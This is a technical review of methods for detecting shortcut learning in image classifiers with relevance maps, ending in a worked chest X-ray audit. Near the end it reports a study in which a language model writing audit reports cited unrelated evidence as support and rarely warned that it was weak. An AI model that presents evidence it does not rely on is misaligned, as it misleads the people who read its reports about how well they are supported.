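Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give formulas for steps 3 and 4. The similarity of two maps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / (2σ²))

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarities form a matrix S, and the eigenvalues come from

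L = I − D⁻¹·S

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each map's total similarity to the others.

Suppose each map consists of two numbers, the relevance on the animal and the relevance in the corner, and four maps are (5, 0), (4, 1), (1, 4) and (0, 5). With σ = 1, the first two have a similarity of 0.37, as do the last two, but the second and third have a similarity of only 0.0001. If we leave out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues of L are about 0, 0, 2 and 2. Each eigenvalue near zero corresponds to a group with almost no links to the rest, so the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

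SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. In the other two, it lay on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The tag produced two groups because SpRAy compares where the relevance lies. A shortcut that appears in a different place in every image could be split across many groups and go unnoticed.

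Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The sorting is automatic, but a person still has to recognise that the maps in a group share a tag.

LRP's more impressive discovery was a shortcut that nobody had suspected in the neural network, which had seemed sound in the horse test. The network's maps for the class "aeroplane" fell into clearly separate groups, and in one of them the relevance lay on the image border. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. An experiment supported the finding, because changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the shortcut when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by eye.

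Current software covers each part of the procedure. Delzer and Bender computed their maps with the package zennit-crp. They then displayed the maps and drew groups by hand in ViRelAy, a program for exploring large sets of maps. Zennit-crp implements concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP that can restrict the backward pass to chosen channels of a layer. The user can also stop the pass at a deeper layer and sort the relevance of its neurons instead of the relevance of the pixels.

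### How often the groups match a known shortcut

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine data sets with known shortcuts. Eight had only 1,000 images each, and the shortcut matched the label so often that the rarest combinations of the two had ten images. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on each data set and used SpRAy to label every image as having the shortcut feature or not.

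The table gives the share of correct labels in the worst and best of the groups that SpRAy found. All the data sets except the follicles came in two versions, which differed in how the shortcut was distributed across the classes.

| Task | Shortcut | More successful version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 98.4% to 100% | 81.8% to 100% |
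| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% to 99.4% | No usable labels |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Breast cancer in tissue images | Tint that differs by hospital | 64.5% to 99.8% | Labels for one class only |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63.4% to 96.5% | |

SpRAy thus produced a full set of labels for five of the nine data sets, but the labels were accurate only for the artificial squares. The figure of 20.0% comes from a group of 30 faces, six of which had the rare combination. The whole data set contained ten such faces. A person looking through the 30 faces might not notice what the six had in common.

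This test is harder than an audit in some ways, because an auditor only needs to notice that a shortcut exists, not label every image correctly, and a larger data set would contain more examples of the rare combinations. But it is also easier, because Delzer and Bender already knew the shortcut and tried several layers, displays and settings until the groups matched it. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew most of the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could have reproduced the results.

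The quality of individual maps was a poor predictor of whether SpRAy would find useful groups. Easily interpreted maps of the faces did not always lead to such groups, while less clear maps of the squares often did. An LRP rule that produces good-looking maps may therefore not work with SpRAy.

In two data sets, SpRAy grouped the images by features other than the intended shortcut. It grouped tissue images by whether they had a black bar across them, and all the images with a bar in that sample showed healthy tissue. It grouped photographs of blond and non-blond people by background colour. The study treats both features as distractions, but an auditor would want to investigate them. The networks may have used the bar and the background, or the maps may have differed just because the images did. Adding a black bar to images of cancerous tissue and rerunning the network would help show whether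 it used the bar.

Several methods for correcting a model also depend on the labels. Anders and others (2022) worked with artefacts such as watermarks and rounded image corners, which occurred in only one class. Their method, P-ClArC, uses the labels to find the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the artefact, then removes that component from every image's activations. A successor, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

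On the follicles, the uncorrected network averaged 72.5% accuracy over the four combinations of label and shortcut. RR-ClArC raised this to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. P-ClArC raised it to 76.6% with the true labels and 78.3% with SpRAy's, so better labels did not always give a better correction. The researchers think this may be due to chance, since most of their validation sets had only two images of each rare combination.

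Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no such labels, did best on six of the nine data sets. It generates altered images that change the network's answer, has an expert judge whether the correct answer has also changed, and retrains the network on the images where it has not. The comparison favours CFKD because Bender helped to develop it and because the "expert" was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, which an auditor would seldom have.

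### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how often people discover shortcuts from maps, which the success of SpRAy on the aeroplanes doesn't show. Three of them had helped introduce the weight test in 2018. According to their summary, Adebayo and others (2020) had found that certain attribution methods could reveal a shortcut, but in tests where the user already knew about it.

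In the 2022 study, the researchers added one of three features to a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that it did not assign to that class, added the feature, and measured the share that it then assigned to the class. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every feature and class.

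They tested four attribution methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) but not LRP. When the image contained the tag or the stripes and the user knew about them, the maps could reveal the shortcut. They were less effective for the blurred background. When the images did not contain the feature, comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks did not reliably reveal the problem.

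This last result should hold for LRP too, although the study did not test it. A map distributes an image's score over the content of that image, so even a perfectly faithful map cannot highlight a tag that the radiograph doesn't have. The failure comes from the choice of images, and an auditor can reduce it by including images from every hospital, scanner and period in the data. SpRAy has the same limitation, because it can only sort maps of the images it receives.

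The attribution methods also raised false alarms, since their maps for images with the added feature could make a normal network appear to depend on it. Some of these alarms may be less wrong than they look, because the study's criterion counts only changes in the predicted class. If a tag slightly raised the logit of every image but almost never changed the predicted class, a map that gave the tag some relevance would be right.

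Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. The SmoothGrad maps were not effective, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only effective explanation was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It was effective only for visible shortcuts, and only among participants who had been warned.

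The study is good evidence that ordinary users should not expect to discover shortcuts by looking at single maps, but weaker evidence about LRP experts who sort thousands of maps. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when the user doesn't know the shortcut, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

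In other cases, LRP did lead to the discovery of a shortcut. Besides the horses and aeroplanes, these include the annotated radiographs and the truck logo that Kauffmann and colleagues found with BiLRP. Their models had learned without labels, so there was no class score for an ordinary LRP map to explain. These cases show that LRP can help people find shortcuts, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many shortcuts the same researchers overlooked, and most of the people who found them were experts in the method.

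### Confirming a suspicion across a data set

Relevance maps are much more useful to an auditor who already suspects a particular feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise taking images that contain the feature and computing maps for the class it is thought to favour. Relevance on the feature in many of these maps supports the suspicion. Adding the feature to images that lack it is a better test, as the Ferrari example showed, but some features are hard to add or remove, such as the patient's sex in a chest X-ray.

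For such cases, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistic called OSCAR, which compares the network under audit with two others. One performs the same task but was trained on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced between the classes, so the shortcut was less useful during training. The other predicts the attribute itself.

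For every test image, OSCAR divides each network's map into regions and ranks them by average attribution, with 1 for the highest. It then takes each region's median rank over all images, which gives one list of ranks per network. OSCAR uses linear regression to remove whatever the balanced network's list predicts from the lists of the audited and attribute networks. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. A high value means that the audited and attribute networks differ from the balanced one in the same regions and in the same direction.

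Suppose the auditor suspects that the chest X-ray classifier uses the hospital's identity. The ranks and remainders for four regions might be:

| | Lower lungs | Upper lungs | Marker | Image edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital network | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Audited network | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Remainder, hospital network | −0.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Remainder, audited network | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |

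The partial correlation between the audited network's ranks and the hospital network's, controlling for the balanced network's, is 1, even though their ordinary correlation is 0. The ordinary correlation misses the similarity because the audited network's relevance still falls mainly on the lower lungs. Where its relevance differs from the balanced network's, it has shifted towards the marker.

OSCAR also produces a map of how much each region contributes to the correlation, by multiplying the region's two standardised remainders. In the example, the marker and the upper lungs each account for 45% of the total. Both remainders for the upper lungs are positive, meaning that both networks rank this region lower than expected, so their product is also positive. A bright region on this map can therefore be one that the audited network neglects, and the auditor should check the sign of the remainders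 before calling it a shortcut.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the faces and X-rays, they trained on 10,000 images, of which only 25 in each class went against the shortcut. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

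They then raised the number of images that went against the shortcut in steps, up to 2,000 per class. The networks' accuracy on the worst-served group rose and the partial correlation fell, to below zero for faces and around zero for X-rays. This is the best evidence for OSCAR, because the statistic followed a change that the researchers had made themselves. A common alternative followed it less closely. For X-ray networks based on ResNet-50, a simple classifier that predicted the patient's sex from internal activations had an area under the curve of 0.924 on the most biased network and 0.909 on the balanced one. Both networks contained the information, but they did not necessarily use it to the same extent.

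Most of these results come from Grad-CAM. When the researchers repeated the analysis with LRP, the correlations were about as stable across training runs as with Grad-CAM for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, more stable for VGG-16, and less stable for MobileNetV3-Large. AttnLRP gave similar patterns on a vision transformer. The LRP analysis kept only positive relevance, so it does not test whether the signs of the relevance scores are right.

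The reported tests probably overstate the significance of the correlations. They shuffle the regions at random and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the observed one. But neighbouring regions of a map usually have similar values, and shuffling removes this similarity. Grad-CAM starts from only 7 by 7 values on a ResNet-50, while the finest division in the study has 784 regions, so most of those regions are not independent.

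The researchers also changed the network's internal features, weakening them in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthening them in regions linked to the task. For faces, the ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the researchers moved the same weights to other places, it averaged 21.1%. For X-rays, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with InceptionV3 it fell slightly. OSCAR therefore located the shortcut in the faces well enough for the researchers to counter it, but hardly did so in the X-rays.

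The evidence for confirming a suspected shortcut is good when the feature is visible and the auditor can add or remove it. For attributes such as sex, OSCAR provides moderate evidence, but it requires attribute labels and two additional networks. Its result is a correlation between locations, so a different feature in the same regions could produce the same result.

### When the shortcut covers the whole image

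Attribution maps are a poor way to find shortcuts that are spread across an image, largely regardless of whether the maps are faithful. Achara and colleagues suggest that the signs of a patient's sex are spread over much of a chest X-ray, partly because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. A scanner's tint or a laboratory's stain colour covers every pixel.

One reason is dilution, since a tint's relevance is spread over every pixel. The tissue images in Delzer and Bender's study are 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 in all. Suppose a tint and a marker of 8 by 8 pixels would each raise the score for cancer by 2. The average relevance per pixel would be 0.031 for the marker and 0.00012 for the tint, which is 256 times less. Software usually scales the colours to the largest values, so the marker would stand out and the tint would be invisible.

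This is worse when the shortcut and the real feature occupy the same pixels. In the horse photographs, the tag and the horse were in different pixels. A pixel of pink tissue, however, has one relevance value, or three if the software keeps the colour channels apart, and each value reflects both the pink tint and the structure of the tissue. If the map highlights a group of cells, a pathologist will naturally think of their shape, although the network may have responded to their colour.

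Statistics computed from the maps do not fully solve the problem. OSCAR uses only the ranks of regions, so a tint that added the same relevance to every region would not change its result. SpRAy can use the relevance of neurons in a deeper layer, where colour and structure may occupy separate channels. Delzer and Bender usually got their best results for the tissue images from the last layers, but in one of the two versions they could not separate the hospitals' tints in both classes.

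They also show a case in which SpRAy handled colour easily. Half of the zeros were red, and all other digits were white. The maps of the zeros fell into two clear groups, which they interpret as the network recognising some zeros by colour and others by shape. The example needs a control, because the green and blue values of a red digit are 0, and most LRP rules give no relevance to inputs with a value of 0. Maps that extend to the pixels could therefore fall into the same two groups even if the network ignored colour. Sorting the maps of a network with random weights would show how much of the grouping comes from the images alone.

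Editing the images is an easier way to test whether a model relies on a tint than reading relevance maps. The auditor can give the images from one hospital the average colour of the other's and measure how the scores change. This requires the auditor to suspect the tint first, and a list of how the hospitals' scanners, stains and image formats differ may be more useful for discovering it than heatmaps.

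### Showing that there is no shortcut

Finding nothing suspicious in a set of maps is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. Suppose an auditor inspects maps of 300 randomly chosen images and finds no shortcut. If the auditor would recognise a shortcut on every map that involved one, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, any shortcut that affects more than 1% of such images. But auditors rarely recognise shortcuts that reliably. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the aeroplane padding when they inspected the maps by eye, and a tint may be invisible on all 300 maps.

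Achara and colleagues suggest retraining a network until its OSCAR correlation falls below a chosen threshold. This is a reasonable screen for one named attribute, but a low correlation could also result from uninformative maps, images that are not aligned with each other, or a shortcut that the network uses only for a small group of patients.

Even an intervention can miss a shortcut. The same researchers removed the direction in their biased networks' activations that best predicted the attribute. The predictions hardly changed, although the accuracy on different groups suggested that the networks relied on the attribute. The information was presumably also available in other directions, like the two traces of the hospital in the first section.

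Tests on data without the shortcut are more informative and don't require a relevance map. In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments with tissue images, a network reached 99.0% accuracy on validation images in which the tint correlated with the diagnosis, but only 55.3% on test images with equal numbers of every combination of tint and diagnosis. Equally high accuracy for every combination would have been good evidence against a harmful dependence on the tint, but not against dependence on other shortcuts, such as the black bar.

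A model's behaviour can sometimes support a claim that it ignores something. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that had learned to play a pinball video game, and its relevance maps gave almost no relevance to the flippers. The maps alone would have been weak evidence that the network ignored the flippers, but it also played without using them, steering the ball by nudging the table.

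## What a relevance map can establish in an audit

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, notes that under assurance standards, auditors should support their conclusions with sufficient and appropriate evidence. In International Standard on Auditing 500, which covers audits of company accounts, "sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, which depends on whether it is relevant to the conclusion and reliable.

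A relevance map explains one output, so a single map is not enough to support a claim about how a classifier generally behaves. More maps help only if the propagation rule suits the claim. For example, if z-plus maps look the same for COVID-19 and pneumonia, a thousand of them are no better than one at showing which diagnosis the marker favours. A map can also be irrelevant to the conclusion, as when a map of the COVID-19 logit does not explain why the classifier preferred COVID-19 to pneumonia. A map's reliability depends on whether it is faithful to the classifier being audited and on who computed it. The standard generally treats evidence that auditors obtain themselves as more reliable than evidence they get indirectly.

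### What the law asks for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the international guidance on machine learning in medical devices explicitly calls for attribution maps. A draft of the Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this was arguably not a duty to explain outputs in the computer-science sense.

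The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps this requirement in Article 13. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help the person overseeing the system. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. It covers listed uses such as credit scoring, but not a classifier that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which would normally include a diagnostic classifier.

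EU data protection law also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice ruled that handing over an algorithm is not enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. This information is closer to a leave-one-out effect than to a relevance map.

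In June 2024, the US, Canadian and UK regulators published joint guiding principles on transparency for medical devices. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, performance and, where available, logic, but don't prescribe a method of explanation. They therefore don't require a supplier to submit relevance maps, and the auditor has no legal reason to prefer such maps to a direct test of the classifier.

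### The argument from a map to a finding

An auditor who relies on a relevance map is making an argument like this:

1. The map gives the marker high relevance for this output.
2. With these propagation rules, LRP is faithful to this classifier.
3. So the classifier relied on the marker for this output.
4. The classifier treats similar radiographs in the same way.
5. So it relies on the marker in similar radiographs.

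Step 1 requires a correct calculation and a record of it, including which output the map explains and whether the software removed negative values or smoothed the map before displaying it. To call a marker's relevance "high", an auditor also needs a baseline, such as the relevance of an equally bright patch elsewhere or of the same marker in a network with random weights.

Step 2 is harder to support. An auditor who asks whether a network relies on a marker usually needs to know whether the output would change if the marker were different. Higgs and colleagues consider LRP suited to auditing which variables a network relies on because it divides up the prediction, but a variable's share of the prediction does not establish that the output would change. A test of step 2 should therefore measure changes in the output. Suppose the auditor replaces the top-ranked region in each of 200 radiographs,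 and in 160 of them the score changes more than it does when a random region is replaced. That supports the map's choice of region in 80% of cases, though the rate could be lower for markers than for lung tissue.

At that rate, step 3 would be wrong about one time in five. The auditor can measure the marker's effect directly by replacing it in this radiograph and running the classifier again, so that step 3 no longer depends on step 2. The general claim that LRP is faithful matters most for features that the auditor cannot edit, such as the signs of a patient's sex.

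Step 4 requires a random sample and a definition of "similar", such as radiographs from the same hospital with the same type of marker. If replacing the marker lowers the score in all 20 radiographs sampled, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it does so in at least 86% of similar radiographs (0.05^(1/20) = 0.86). Even if the marker affects every score equally, replacing it may change only some diagnoses. If the marker adds 1 to the score and the threshold is 0, replacing it changes the diagnosis of a patient who scores 0.5 but not of one who scores 3.

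The conclusion in step 5 applies only to the current version of the classifier. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations differed in an example where the predictions matched. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rank such features differently. An auditor can still establish what one fixed classifier does, but a retrained classifier needs a new test.

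### Why low relevance is weaker evidence

The negative argument is that the classifier does not rely on the marker because the map shows little or no relevance there. To establish this, an auditor has to rule out every realistic change to the marker that would move the output, whereas one such change is enough to show reliance.

A single feature is enough to make the argument fail, even without a redundant copy of the same information. Let x be the brightness of the marker, and compare two models:

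p = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x)

q = 1

At x = 1, both outputs are 1. The ReLU neuron in p is off, so no LRP rule passes any relevance to x, and the map is blank for both models. But setting x to 0 lowers p to 0 and leaves q at 1. The blank map of p correctly shows that small changes to x have no effect, since any brightness above 0.5 gives the same output, but it doesn't show what happens when the marker is removed.

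### Do the impossibility results cover LRP?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a reference set, which may be a single input. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

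The theorem concerns a user who looks at a feature's attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user's rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses, each measured on the worst-case model, cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the input. Suppose a model has one feature, x, with an input of x = 1 and a reference of x = 0. The model could be f(x) = x. It could also be a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then follows 2 − x. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, so a complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

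The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the range of changes the user asks about, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain such bent functions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider both assumptions mild for neural networks. Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once. The theorem itself covers complete and linear methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that users can answer questions about sufficiently small changes with the plain gradient.

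The theorem mostly does not apply to LRP. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 is complete for a reference of zero, because the relevances add up to the output and an all-zero input gives an output of 0. But doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so it cannot compute the bent function above, and the theorem's assumption about rich models fails. Adding biases makes the network rich enough, but then LRP-0 is no longer complete, because negative biases can make the relevances add up to more than the output. The z-plus rule is not linear. If two separate parts of a network contribute 2 and −1, the rule gives the first part's feature a relevance of 1, although that feature would get 2 if its part were the whole network.

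This gives an auditor little reassurance, because p and q above have the same LRP map but behave differently, and that example does not depend on the theorem. LRP-0 shares the gradient's advantage for small changes, since dividing a pixel's relevance by the pixel's value, when that value is not zero, gives the gradient, but replacing a marker is a large change.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. They did not test LRP, and they treated single pixels as features, so the results do not show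 how well a map predicts the effect of a whole marker.

Their remedy is to query the model directly. If the output can change by at most L per unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect larger than ε within a distance δ, then n random queries detect it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. The researchers calculate that a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten pixels that can change together. A marker of 8 by 8 pixels would require too many queries to be feasible. A negative finding therefore has to be limited to realistic changes. For example, an audit could find that swapping the hospital's own markers moves the score by less than 0.1 in nearly all of a random sample.

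### Choices, disagreements and blank maps

Even a suitable rule gives poor evidence if the auditor chooses it after looking at the maps. Suppose an unfaithful map would highlight the marker by chance 20% of the time. If the auditor tries ten settings whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one map highlights the marker is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. In practice, maps from different settings resemble each other, so the chance would be lower, but readers can't estimate it unless the auditor reports every setting tried.

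Using several attribution methods does not remove the problem, because they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and others found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They advise treating a disagreement between two methods as informative only after checking that both explain the same output, use the same features and have comparable references, and that neither result is a rough approximation.

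Agreement between attributions needs the same scrutiny. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) compared combinations of models and attribution methods, not including LRP, on four data sets of network traffic and found an average rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.31. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients reached 0.97 on one data set when applied to the same network with the same way of choosing a reference. The researchers think this shared reference helps to explain the agreement, so the two methods do not independently confirm each other.

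A software fault is harder to notice than a disagreement. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on a transformer-based detector of AI-generated photographs. The relevance method for transformers by Chefer and others gave an all-zero map for every image because the software returned no gradients for the attention layers. A version of Grad-CAM gave blank maps for 7 of 200 edited images. The study did not benchmark LRP, but LRP software also depends on how a library implements each layer.

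A blank map caused by a fault looks the same as one showing that the marker had no relevance. The auditor should count all-zero maps, compare the total relevance with the output, and investigate any gap that biases or the epsilon-rule cannot explain. For a ReLU network, the auditor can also use LRP-0 in every layer and check that the result matches gradient times input. This tests whether relevance reaches the input correctly, but it doesn't test the code for the other rules.

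Maps can also mislead when the audited party supplies the maps or the model, and Bordt and colleagues describe the conflict of interest this creates. They advise an auditor who can query the model to ignore the supplied explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This is good advice for confirming a suspicion, but they go too far, at least for images, in calling explanations useless once an auditor has this access. Their examples are tables with named columns, which an auditor can test one by one. A radiograph has no such list of features, so a map that the auditor computes can suggest what to test.

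### One finding, from map to tested claim

Suppose the auditor has access to the chest X-ray classifier and 400 radiographs from the new hospital, one per patient to keep the cases independent. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited images based on only 217 scenes, and their uncertainty intervals widened by 5% to 64% when they counted scenes instead of edited images. The numbers in the rest of this example are invented.

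Before computing any maps, the auditor writes down:

- the output to explain, which is the COVID-19 logit minus the pneumonia logit;
- the rules, which are the epsilon-rule in the fully connected layers and the gamma-rule with γ = 0.25 in the convolutional layers, with the version of the software;
- the criterion for a flagged marker, which is that its region is among the tenth of regions with the highest relevance;
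- the intervention, which is to replace the marker with background that matches its surroundings, and the control, which is to do the same to a patch of equal size elsewhere outside the lungs;
- the treatment of failures, which is that a blank map counts as unflagged and a failed edit stays in the report.

The auditor uses half of the radiographs to test the rules on this classifier. Replacing the five highest-ranked regions lowers the output by 2.1 on average, compared with 1.6 for the regions ranked highest by gradient times input and 0.8 for random regions. Kuturin and colleagues accept a map only if the uncertainty interval for its advantage over a control is entirely above zero, and these maps pass that test. The maps flag the marker in 118 of the 200 radiographs, which makes it a candidate.

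The other 200 radiographs provide the evidence for the finding. The auditor replaces the marker in all of them, since testing only those where the map flags it would exaggerate the effect. Six edits fail because the marker overlaps the shoulder. The effect in the table is the fall in the output after replacing the marker, minus the fall after replacing the control patch.

| | Radiographs | Average effect | Diagnoses changed by replacing the marker |
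|---|---|---|---|
| Marker flagged | 120 | 1.9 | 16 |
| Marker not flagged | 74 | 0.3 | 5 |
| All | 194 | 1.3 | 21 |

The 95% interval for the overall effect is 1.0 to 1.6. Because the output is a difference of logits, an effect of 1.3 multiplies the odds of COVID-19 against pneumonia by about 3.7. Replacing the control patch changes three diagnoses. The auditor also reports the 29 radiographs in which the marker has no more effect than the control patch. Counting the failed edits, the marker determines the diagnosis in 21 to 27 of the 200 patients.

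The auditor can now report that the classifier relies on the marker in radiographs from this hospital, how strongly it does so and how often this changes the diagnosis. The auditor got the idea of testing the marker from the maps, and the marker had a larger effect in the radiographs where the maps flagged it. But five of the 21 changed diagnoses came from radiographs where the map had not flagged the marker, so an auditor who cleared those radiographs based on their maps would have been wrong. The auditor also still does not know whether the classifier uses other traces of the hospital.

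A second kind of replacement would make the finding more secure. When Kuturin and colleagues filled regions with the average colour instead of blurring them, one family of methods went from doing better than random maps to doing worse. They observed this on an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited images as real and for which no map had beaten a random one. On their final detector, 12 of 17 maps beat a random one for edited images, and 8 of 17 did for fully generated images. Testing the rules on an earlier version of the X-ray classifier would therefore be a poor substitute for testing them on the current one.

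### Profiles, packages and checklists

Several recent proposals would standardise parts of this procedure. Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items. Studies should report:

1. the model and the output explained
2. what counts as a feature and how the map was processed for display
3. the reference
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling method
6. which mathematical properties the method has
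7. approximation error and random seeds
8. the result of a randomization test
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failure modes that may apply

An auditor who follows the list gives others most of what they need to reproduce the map. For LRP, the rule and settings for each layer need a separate entry. The list does not require the auditor to intervene on the feature named in the finding, and the claim about the marker could be wrong even if the average score under item 9 is good.

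El-Mahmoud and colleagues propose an evidence profile with six separate entries: agreement with the model, repeatability, stability after an attack on the input and its repair, agreement between methods, usefulness for selecting features, and cost. Keeping them separate is sensible because LRP always gives the same map for the same input, so it would score perfectly on repeatability even if the map were unfaithful. Only agreement with the model measures faithfulness directly, and the result depends on how the test is set up. For LIME, a version of the method that respects the rules of network traffic reversed the sign of this entry in 5 of 12 comparisons.

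*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) focuses on how people interpret explanations. In its example, a loan applicant learns that she would have been approved with $10,000 more in her account. She will assume that an even larger increase would also work, but this can be false for a complex model. Readers may make similar assumptions about a relevance map, and an explanation card for the marker finding could address them. It would state that flagged markers had larger effects on average, that an unflagged marker could still change the diagnosis, and that nobody had tested the signs of the relevance in other regions.

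Yoo's evidence packages concern a different risk, that a report may cite evidence without depending on it. A language model wrote audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy and was given various kinds of evidence about a second model's internal workings, though not relevance maps. In one condition, this internal evidence came from a different passage. The reports still cited 9.65 pieces of evidence on average, compared with 10.13 when the internal evidence matched the passage. Reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports as largely correct about the policy but seriously at fault in their use of evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

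The reports could be right because the policy passage was enough to answer the question. Similarly, a finding about a classifier can be right because, for example, the auditor already knew that the hospitals used different markers. Human auditors may be more careful than the small language model in Yoo's study, but the same control is easy to run on them. A colleague receives the draft finding with relevance maps from other radiographs. If the finding seems just as well supported, the original maps were not contributing to it.
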